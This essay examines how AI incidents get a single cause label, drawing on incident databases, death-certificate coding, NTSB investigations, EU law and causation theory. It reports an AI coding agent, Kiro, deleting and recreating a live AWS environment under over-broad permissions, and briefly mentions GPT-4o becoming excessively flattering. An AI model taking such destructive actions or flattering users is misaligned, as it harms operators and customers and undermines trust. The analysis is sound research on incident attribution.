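# What it means to assign a single cause to an AI incident

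## What counts as an AI incident, and how one event gets several causes

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. Some definitions also include events that nearly ended in harm. Public databases collect such events, regulators require companies to report some of the serious ones, and journalists write about them. Many of these accounts name a single cause, such as bad data, a failed algorithm, careless deployment or a lack of monitoring. Database editors, accident investigators and philosophers disagree about whether such a label can be a finding of fact, and under what conditions.

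*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists two collections among the best-known public records of AI incidents. They are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from a community of contributors, and the monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025). The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event in which an AI system "is implicated" and which allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment (Atherton and McGregor,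 *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026).

Definitions of an AI incident differ most visibly over near misses. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm happened, and classes events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. The AI Incident Database accepts a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a definition affects what people monitor and report, and what the law obliges them to do.

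The two definitions are closer on causation. "Indirectly leads to" is a loose requirement, and so is "implicated", since Atherton and McGregor tell their editors that the AI system need not be the sole or dominant cause. An event can therefore be an AI incident even if AI is only one of its causes.

### The four labels

The usual candidate causes fall under four labels. "Data" covers what a system learned from and the information it works with once it is running. For example, a data scientist trains a model on flawed data, and its predictions come out wrong. "Algorithm" covers the model, the methods that trained it and the resulting behaviour, as when a self-driving car misreads road signs and causes a collision. "Deployment" covers where an organisation uses a system, how it configures it and what it permits it to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025)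 mentions a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. "Oversight" covers the people and procedures that should catch errors, such as a physician who accepts the wrong treatment suggested by an AI diagnosis tool.

The other three examples come from a table by Perset and colleagues. They classify the first, flawed training data, as human error because a person trained the model on it, which shows how loosely the labels fit.

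### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

Cost Explorer is a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, use to track their spending. In mid-December 2025 it failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and had begun with Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, which can change software itself as well as suggest changes. Engineers had allowed Kiro to carry out certain changes, and according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

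The permissions matter a good deal here. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports instead that Kiro itself normally needs sign-off from two humans. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon described a weaker default, in which Kiro asks for authorization before acting and users configure which actions it can take. This coverage does not establish whether somebody had turned off the authorization request or had approved the deletion.

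Amazon rejected the story in a public reply. It wrote that the interruption was the result of "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, since the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one region and prompting no customer inquiries. Afterwards AWS trained staff and introduced further safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

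Apart from the label, the two sides agree on quite a lot. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had gone down in December. Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, which concedes that the tool was in use. Amazon itself disclosed that the engineer's permissions were too broad and announced the peer review. The 13-hour duration and the deletion were reported by the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources. Amazon called the interruption brief and did not address the deletion in its published reply.

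The two sides disagree about whether AI belongs in the explanation at all and whether there was a second outage. The newspaper's sources described one involving the AI assistant Amazon Q Developer, and a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later said that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false".

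The incident databases also differ on the cause of the 13-hour outage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both accounts, each qualified with "reportedly", and doesn't choose between them. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the outage to the AI system's malfunction rather than to user error, though its text is labeled as AI-generated and not an official view.

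### What the interruption depended on

A simple way to look for causes without first choosing a label is to ask whether the event would still have happened if one factor were removed and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, that factor is a but-for cause. Philosophers and computer scientists have more exact definitions, partly because this one gives wrong answers in some cases. Atherton and McGregor give their editors a practical version of this test, which is whether the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority.

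On the public account, at least three conditions pass:

- Kiro deleted the environment and rebuilt it. Had it made a smaller change, Cost Explorer would presumably have kept running. This condition fits the label "algorithm".
- The engineer's role carried more permissions than intended, and Kiro worked with those permissions. Amazon's account implies that a correctly configured role would have blocked the change. This fits "deployment".
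- Nobody else had to approve the change. A colleague who saw a request to delete a live environment would probably have refused it. This fits "oversight".

The evidence for these causes is uneven. Amazon itself says the permissions were too broad, while the report of the deletion comes from unnamed employees. The missing approval is an omission, so calling it a cause requires guessing what a reviewer would have done, and reviewers do sometimes approve things without checking them carefully.

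Nothing in the published accounts points to "data", and a later episode at the same company is a better example of that label. In March 2026 Amazon was investigating a series of failures on its retail website, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an AI agent had taken inaccurate advice from an old wiki. The label was in dispute there too. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". An internal document had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for.

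The list of conditions for the Kiro case could be longer. The engineers gave the job to Kiro when they could have done it by hand. Engadget notes that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for the tool, though nobody outside the company can tell whether the goal made a difference that day. Even the existence of Cost Explorer counts as a condition, because the failure could not have happened without it. The but-for test includes trivial conditions along with important ones and does not rank them.

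The categories also overlap. Amazon's "user error" is what Perset and colleagues would call operator error, which includes incorrect configuration; they keep "user error" for mistakes people make while interacting with a system. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its operators and workflows. On their definition, the engineer's role could be part of the AI system, and the two causes in "user error, not AI" would no longer be mutually exclusive.

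### Actual causes, root causes and selection

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of causal claim. An actual cause brought about a particular event, while a general causal tendency concerns what usually brings about events of that kind. For example, smoking tends to cause lung cancer, but that does not establish that it caused a particular patient's cancer. Amazon's claim that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool" is a general one. So is its remark, which The Decoder also reports, that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. Both can be true even if Kiro's deletion was an actual cause of the December interruption. Likewise, one outage is very little evidence about whether coding agents are more dangerous than engineers typing commands.

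A contributing factor is one of several factors that together produced an event, and not necessarily the main one. For example, Ezell and colleagues discuss OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to training, which "had looked beneficial individually", may have produced the flattery in combination. If so, looking for a single bad change may be a mistake. The OECD's reporting form uses the term differently. On that form, a "contributing factor" is an AI system that played a secondary role, while a "direct cause" is one that was the primary reason for the incident. Ticking either box therefore ranks the AI system against the other causes, although the form allows people to tick several.

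"Root cause" is a stronger term, meaning the factor that an investigation treats as the origin of the event and the thing to correct. In practice, people often treat it and the weaker notion as the same. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found no field for causes in either of the two databases they compared. They proposed a field that would hold "root causes or contributing factors" without distinguishing them.

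Causal selection means picking one of an event's many causes and calling it "the" cause. Everyone does this in ordinary speech, usually without noticing. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in systems that run AI models for customers, is unusually open about how it was done. When an incident had several contributing factors, the researchers chose the one mentioned first in the written summary. This rule gives each incident a single cause, but which cause it gets depends on the order in which someone happened to write things down.

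In the Kiro dispute, too, each side picked one cause, with Amazon naming the excess permissions and the newspaper's sources naming the agent. The permissions would have done no harm that day if nothing had used them to delete the environment, and the deletion would apparently have failed with narrower permissions.

### Why people ask for a cause

People want a cause for different reasons, and the reason affects what would count as a good answer.

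One purpose of assigning a cause is to prevent a repeat. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this among the main uses of incident information, and it was the founding idea of the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts that the database took aviation's incident reporting as its model. For this purpose, the useful cause is one that somebody can change. AWS could require peer review without first deciding whether Kiro or the engineer was to blame, and Amazon described the new safeguards as a way to stop the event "from happening again".

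Another purpose is to hold someone answerable by establishing who owes an explanation, a remedy or compensation. In this case Amazon built and deployed the agent, Kiro, and employed the engineer, so "user error" keeps responsibility within the company but moves it away from a product that Amazon also sells by subscription. Being a but-for cause is not enough to make someone answerable, because many blameless things are but-for causes. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean that a system was solely responsible or that its developer broke the law.

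The remaining reason is to count incidents by type. Insurers want to estimate risks, and researchers want to know which kinds of failure are common, so each case has to be categorized by a rule that everyone applies the same way. Even with a perfect rule, the totals would be hard to interpret. According to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), incident data can help explain why systems fail but can't show how likely they are to fail, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and many incidents may go unreported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats the totals as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

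The same label can be useful for one of these purposes but not another. An AWS administrator who reads "misconfigured access controls" knows exactly what to fix, but a researcher counting coding-agent failures would leave out the Kiro case if they took the phrase at face value.

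## The case for recording one cause

Researchers who count incidents by type have the best reason to want exactly one cause label per incident, because the counts then add up to the number of incidents. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) sorted 150 failures of systems built from several AI components into five categories. They put 38 under retrieval (finding documents for the model to work from), 31 under generation, 29 under tools, 28 under orchestration (coordinating the steps) and 24 under integration. Retrieval therefore accounts for about a quarter of the failures. If incidents could have several labels, the shares could add up to more than 100 percent, and a rise in one category might only mean that the annotators had become more thorough.

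Recording a single cause also makes firms easier to compare. A company that lists six factors for every incident will look worse in most categories than one that lists two, even if their systems fail in the same ways. Requiring both to record one cause per incident removes that difference.

Giving each incident a single label can also help engineers decide where to start. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* attributed about 60 percent of 156 serious incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40 percent of those incidents were timeouts. A team that can fix only one thing this quarter could reasonably start with timeouts.

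Finally, some decisions have a deadline. A regulator may need to know within days whether an AI system was involved in a death, and a court has to rule for one side or the other even if the evidence never becomes clear.

### The underlying cause of death

Death statistics are probably the best-developed example of recording one cause by rule. According to the World Health Organization's page *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 that the main tables should list each death under its "underlying cause". This is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury. Recording this cause is useful because public health measures prevent deaths by breaking such chains.

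WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) sets out the procedure for choosing one cause of death. A doctor fills in a certificate whose first part has four lines. The condition that led directly to death goes on the top line, and each line is "due to" the one below it. The second part lists other contributing conditions. A coder provisionally selects the first condition on the lowest line used if it could have caused everything above it. Otherwise, the coder works down from the top, reading each line from left to right, and takes the first condition that could have caused the one above. Later steps replace vague or trivial answers and make other substitutions. WHO also offers a program, DORIS, that applies the rules automatically and shows its steps.

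In two of the guide's examples, the start of the causal chain depends on the order in which the doctor wrote down the conditions. In the first, a patient dies of pneumonia, due to "hip fracture and heart failure", due to "tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis", and the chain starts with the trip on the carpet. In the second, the doctor has written the same conditions but put heart failure before hip fracture and atherosclerosis before the trip, so the chain starts with atherosclerosis. Later steps may still change either result.

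The rules can even override the definition. In another example, generalised atherosclerosis starts a chain that leads to coronary atherosclerosis and then to a heart attack. Special instructions for heart disease move the selected cause up the certificate twice, so the death is counted in the statistics as a heart attack.

WHO tells coders to follow its instructions "whether they might be considered medically correct or not", because the aim is useful statistics. It also asks countries not to correct apparent errors on their own, since that would make their figures harder to compare with other countries'. Coders must also record all the other conditions on the certificate, so the single cause is only a summary of a longer record.

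### Probable cause and the Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, also names a cause for each accident it investigates. Congress requires it to determine "probable causes". It does not assign fault, and the law bars parties from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. Its members vote on the cause, with no equivalent of the coder's steps.

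One of the NTSB's best-known AI cases is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. A test vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if a collision could no longer be avoided, even to lessen the impact, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact.

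The Board's three members voted unanimously on the probable cause, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The Board does not sort causes into data, algorithm, deployment and oversight, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| What the Board named | Its status | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| The operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her | Probable cause | Oversight |
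| Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate | Contributing | Deployment |
| Uber supervised its vehicle operators ineffectively | Contributing | Oversight |
| Uber did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works | Contributing | Oversight |
| The pedestrian, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk | Further contributing | None of the four |
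| Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee testing | Further contributing | Oversight |

The Board traced all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture.

"Algorithm" is missing from the table. The Board's 19 findings do include the software's failure to classify the pedestrian, as a limitation whose risks Uber had not managed adequately. In another finding, the Board criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which would fit "deployment". But if an editor copied only the probable cause into a database, the entry for a death in which a self-driving car did not recognise a pedestrian would not mention the car's software.

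The Board had reasonable grounds for its choice. It pointed out that the system was still in development and was expected to fail sometimes, so safety depended on the backups. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the operator's inattention passes a but-for test. The software's failure would presumably pass too, since a car that had recognised the pedestrian five seconds earlier could have slowed down. The Board gave no criterion in its conclusions for ranking one failure above the other.

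Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls it inexplicable that the Board identified the loss of vigilance that comes with a routine route, yet named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The Board's own chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also emphasised the role of the organisation, which he said had not put safety first. ISHN, a workplace safety trade publication, quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of its decisions.

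The case also counts against the claim that a single cause makes it clear what to fix. The Board made six recommendations: two to the federal highway safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. They concern safety plans, reviews of test applications and safety management, so they mainly address the contributing factors. If the Board had published only its probable cause, the obvious lesson would have been that operators should put their phones away, which Uber's rules already required.

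### How many causes the AI schemes allow

Most AI incident schemes are less strict than WHO's. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which the AI Incident Database hosts, describes what a system was for, how it worked and which technical failures led to the harm, and it allows more than one failure per incident. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* applies it to a case in which Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator gets the goal, translation, from the news reports, infers the methods from similar incidents and expert knowledge, and then uses the methods to infer the failures. The paper lists two failures for this case, distributional bias and limited training data.

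Each label has a confidence marker, either "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed and a "potential" failure as one that probably did. Pittaras and McGregor found that labels in the first batch of annotations, which covered about 12 percent of the database, were split roughly evenly between the two because public reports contain so little technical detail. The markers express confidence that a factor contributed but don't rank factors by importance.

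When incidents can have several labels, the label totals no longer sum to the number of incidents. The five most common "known" failures on the GMF page total 232 labels, but Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted only 188 annotated incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Annotators may have added incidents since then, but the labels clearly overlap. The taxonomy also focuses on technical failures, so it is little help in describing the role of the police who acted on a machine translation.

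The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from many sources, instead uses a causal scheme with three fields, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. Entity is human, AI or other; intent is intentional, unintentional or other; and timing is before deployment, after deployment or other. An incident therefore gets one value in each field, but none of the values is a cause in the sense that "data" or "oversight" is. For Tempe, intent is easy to classify, but the entity could be the operator or the software, and it is unclear whether a test vehicle on a public road counts as deployed. Using "other" for both fields would avoid these choices but record very little about the incident.

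The OECD's reporting form has boxes for "direct cause" and "contributing factor", which record something about the AI system's importance without requiring a single cause for the event.

The strictest AI examples come from studies of engineering failures. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* allowed one of four root causes per incident: infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine or operations. When more than one applied, it used the factor that the incident summary named first, much as WHO's coders read a line from left to right. Any two people can follow this rule, and it always produces an answer.

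AI incidents have no equivalent yet to WHO's rules for recording causes of death. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies covers the whole database. They don't think having several taxonomies is necessarily a problem, since different schemes answer different questions, but they think inconsistent classification limits what analysts can compare.

### Causation under a deadline

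The EU's AI Act uses a causal judgement for a different purpose, to decide who must report what. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the provider at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident is a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

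Under the draft's but-for test, an incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The causal link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical image and a physician then makes the wrong diagnosis. The test gives a yes-or-no answer about one possible cause, and the harm may have any number of other causes.

The next paragraph of the draft complicates this. It limits causation to cases where the incident is not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". In many incidents both the system and a user will pass the but-for test, and the paragraph has no rule for them. A provider would then have to decide whose error the incident was really "due to", which is the same choice that Amazon made when it described the Kiro outage as user error and not AI. (That outage would hardly count as a serious incident under the Act.)

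This wording comes from a draft and could change. The Commission took comments until November 7, 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems.

A court, however, cannot issue an incomplete judgment and finish it later. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 10 eases this burden with several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut. The court presumes the defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage,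 or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It presumes the causal link if the claimant has proved the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. The court must also presume the defect, the link or both if the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence. The directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

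A presumption of this kind determines which party loses when the evidence doesn't establish the cause. It isn't evidence of what happened, so a database editor who entered "defective algorithm" because a court applied one would be misreading the judgment. It also doesn't require a single cause. Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. A related proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

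### Whether a repeatable label tracks anything

The main objection is that a rule can make coders agree without making them right. If coders always chose the contributing factor that came first in the alphabet, they would agree almost perfectly, but the resulting statistics would be useless.

The inference study shows how this could happen. Its researchers relabelled 31 incidents and compared the results with the original labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89, which is very good. But where an incident had several factors, the labellers were partly agreeing about which one the summary mentioned first. They could do that reliably even if the summary listed the factors in no particular order.

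Paul and Nandy's figures are open to a similar doubt. They classify each failure by the boundary between components where it originates, and report a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling differences. But they also write that generation failures often stem from retrieval that had already degraded, so some of the 31 incidents under "generation" might equally belong under "retrieval", with the total still 150.

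Even the boundaries of a single event can be unclear. Paeth and colleagues, who work in AI incident reporting, describe several such ambiguities in their records. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and an editor could record one incident or one for each family. Other systems fail many people in nearly the same way, and some harms, such as a recommendation system's effect on political debate, may be visible only across a whole population. If each event gets one label, the counts for all labels sum to the number of events, but those counts depend heavily on how editors divide the events.

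Paeth and colleagues treat uncertainty about causes as a separate and deeper problem. Determining whether the harm would have happened without the AI system requires reasoning about events that did not occur, and it may be impossible if, for example, the logs are gone. A mandatory reporting law would not remove this uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues still see value in recording incidents, since aviation and cybersecurity face similar uncertainty, but they want records to show when a cause is uncertain.

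Some accident investigators no longer name "the cause". The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports "contributing factors", which are roughly events or conditions without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating air accidents, lets investigators list causes, contributing factors or both. These bodies investigate accidents in depth and want to prevent the next one, so their practice is decent evidence that prevention does not require naming a single cause. It is weaker evidence about whether statistics require one, because compiling statistics is not their main job.

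Defenders of single labels can reply, fairly convincingly, that a sensible rule chooses only from factors that have already passed some causal test. WHO's coders have to check that each condition on the death certificate could have caused the one above it, and the NTSB had grounds for thinking that an attentive operator would have made a difference. The label therefore names a real cause, or at least a plausible one. The rule is a way to choose among causes, and alphabetical order would be a bad way to choose because it has nothing to do with what the statistics are for.

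Supporters of recording one cause can also argue that a biased rule may still be useful for comparisons. Suppose a tie-break rule always undercounts configuration errors by a third. The recorded number is too low, but if it doubles from one year to the next, the real number has probably doubled too. The comparison works only while the bias stays the same. A company that redesigned its incident summaries to list configuration first could create a new trend in its recorded causes without any change in its systems.

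The best part of the reply is that recording one cause doesn't require discarding the others. WHO asks for every condition on the death certificate to be coded, the NTSB publishes contributing factors, and GMF annotators attach the passages that support each label. Someone who distrusts the selection can apply a different rule to the same records. On this view, the mistake is to publish the single label alone or read it as a full explanation.

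How well the reply applies to AI depends on the quality of the records. WHO's rules apply to a form filled in by a doctor who has considered the death. The doctor is supposed to put the start of the chain on the lowest line, so a condition's position usually reflects a medical judgement. Public reports of AI incidents rarely contain a comparable judgement by someone who has examined the system. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, and a selection rule can only choose among causes that someone has recorded.

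## The view that all of an incident's causes have equal standing

A coding rule can pick one cause from a record, but it doesn't settle whether that factor was more of a cause than the others. Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, held that no condition is more of a cause than the rest: "The cause of a phenomenon is the assemblage of its conditions". On this view, people may have good practical reasons to single out one condition, but the others are causes just as much.

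David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* illustrates the point with a car crash. The road was icy, a tire was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was approaching. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Suppose one person says the cause was the bald tire, another says the drunkenness, and a third says the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. In Lewis's view, they disagree only about which part of the crash's causal history matters most for some inquiry, such as finding what was easiest to fix or most deserving of blame, and not about what that history includes.

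The history also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis admitted that calling the petrol a cause would be strange in ordinary conversation, but he didn't think it would be false.

Calling the whole set of conditions "the cause" does not give a single answer. As Lewis pointed out, if one complete set of conditions was enough for the crash, so were other complete sets at later moments. There is also no one right way to divide a history into causes. A tire's baldness can be counted as one cause, or as two if its inner and outer halves are counted separately. Counting causes therefore proves very little. Someone might argue that the Kiro outage was mainly a human failure because two of its three causes were human, but an opponent could split the agent's decision into three bad steps, and then most of the causes would be the agent's.

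### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

If every event has many causes, there should be a test for which conditions count as causes. Mackie (1965) proposed one, using the example of a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down without other conditions, such as flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Together with the short circuit, these conditions were enough for the fire, but they would not have been enough without it. This set of conditions was not necessary, because the house could have caught fire in some other way.

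Mackie concluded that a cause, in cases like this, is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Philosophers call this an "INUS condition". In the later version that Strevens (2007) summarises, Mackie required the part to be "non-redundant", which states the same idea more clearly. The condition is "unnecessary" because one kind of effect can come about in several different ways, as Mill had noticed in *A System of Logic*. This differs from the claim that each particular event has many causes.

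Under the formula, the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler have equal standing, because each was a necessary part of the same sufficient set. Likewise, according to the public account of the Kiro outage, the deletion, the broad permissions and the missing review were each a necessary part of a set that was enough to produce the outage.

### Where simple dependence fails

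Lewis built on the but-for test in his 1973 theory, in which an event depends on its but-for causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that Lewis judged what would have happened otherwise by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Roughly, an effect depends on a cause if the effect is also missing from the worlds most like ours in which the cause is missing. An event's causes are everything it depends on, directly or through a chain of dependences.

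The but-for test gives the wrong answer in cases of overdetermination, where two or more factors were each enough to produce the event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses two companies that pollute a river. One dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, the other dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill the fish, they would have died even if only one of the companies had polluted. Neither company therefore passes the but-for test, although together they plainly killed the fish.

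In preemption, one factor produces an event that another would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet almost everyone would say that she broke the bottle and Billy did not.

Chains of dependence don't solve this problem. Billy's rock was always right behind Suzy's, so the shattering did not depend on hers at any point in its flight. Under Mackie's formula, too many things qualify as causes instead, because Billy's accurate throw, with the bottle standing there, was also part of a set of conditions sufficient for a broken bottle.

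Lewis later revised his theory because of cases like these. In the 2000 version, which Goh (2020) sets out, one event influences another if small changes to when or how the first happened would have changed when or how the second happened. If Suzy had thrown slightly harder, the bottle would have broken slightly sooner and into different pieces, whereas small changes to Billy's throw would have altered almost nothing. The test in the European Commission's draft guidance, whether harm would have occurred "in its concrete form", could presumably give the same result. The drawback of this approach is that anything affecting the details becomes a candidate cause, even a breeze that slowed Suzy's rock by a hundredth of a second.

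### Structural equations and the Halpern-Pearl definition

In *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead used variables to describe a situation and equations to specify how some variables depend on others. Factors outside the model determine the "exogenous" variables, which represent background conditions. The equations determine the rest, called "endogenous" variables.

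An equation of this kind works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, so the equation has the reading on the left and the pressure on the right. To find out what would happen if somebody forced the needle upwards, the modeller replaces the equation for the reading with the new value and solves the others again, which leaves the pressure unchanged. This operation, called an intervention, replaces Lewis's comparison of possible worlds.

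Halpern and Pearl define causes with equations that already describe causal influence. They argued that this is not circular because the equations contain general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start fires, and they use the definition to work out from this knowledge what caused one particular fire.

Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is the simplest of the three main versions. Take a factor X that had the value x, and an outcome that occurred. X = x is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

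- **AC1:** X really had the value x, and the outcome really occurred.
- **AC2:** There is another value for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly none), such that changing X to that value while holding everything in W at its actual value would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3:** X contains nothing superfluous. X may be several factors taken together, but then no smaller group of them may satisfy AC1 and AC2.

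If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit match was a cause of a forest fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would be a cause too.

For Suzy and Billy, the model needs a variable for each rock that records whether it hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause under any choice of W, the set of variables held fixed, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

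The original definition has a more permissive AC2, which also allows W to take values it did not actually have, so one may imagine that Billy never threw. To limit this freedom, it requires that the outcome still occur when X has its actual value and W has the imagined values, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. This rules out Billy's throw as a cause, because if Suzy doesn't throw and "Billy's rock hits" returns to its actual value of "no", the bottle stays whole.

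Even so, some factors that did nothing count as causes under the original definition. Halpern retells an example in which one person loads a gun that nobody fires, while someone else shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death. The equivalent in an incident report would be a misconfigured account that nobody used that day. Loading the unused gun is not a cause under the update that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, or under the modified definition.

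Halpern proved that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, and that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) also studied a definition inspired by the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples, that definition gives the same results as theirs.

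### The Kiro outage as a model

The following model of the Kiro outage is a stipulation, meant to show how the definitions work. It is not a finding about what happened inside Amazon. Each variable is 1 if the condition held and 0 if it did not:

- A: the agent chose to delete the environment, and not to make a smaller change.
- P: the permissions were broader than intended.
- R: no reviewer examined the change. (If one had, the model assumes a refusal.)
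- O: the outage happened.

The equation is O = A and P and R, and all four variables were in fact 1. If any one of A, P or R is 0, O is 0 and there is no outage. Each is therefore a but-for cause, and so an actual cause under every version of the definition. Two of them together, such as A and P, are not a further cause, because AC3 excludes any group that contains a smaller cause.

Now suppose, again hypothetically, that Kiro had two ways to delete the environment. It could delete it directly if the permissions were broad, or it could submit the deletion to an automated release system, which would carry it out unless a reviewer refused. The absence of either safeguard would then have been enough to let the deletion through, so the equation becomes O = A and (P or R).

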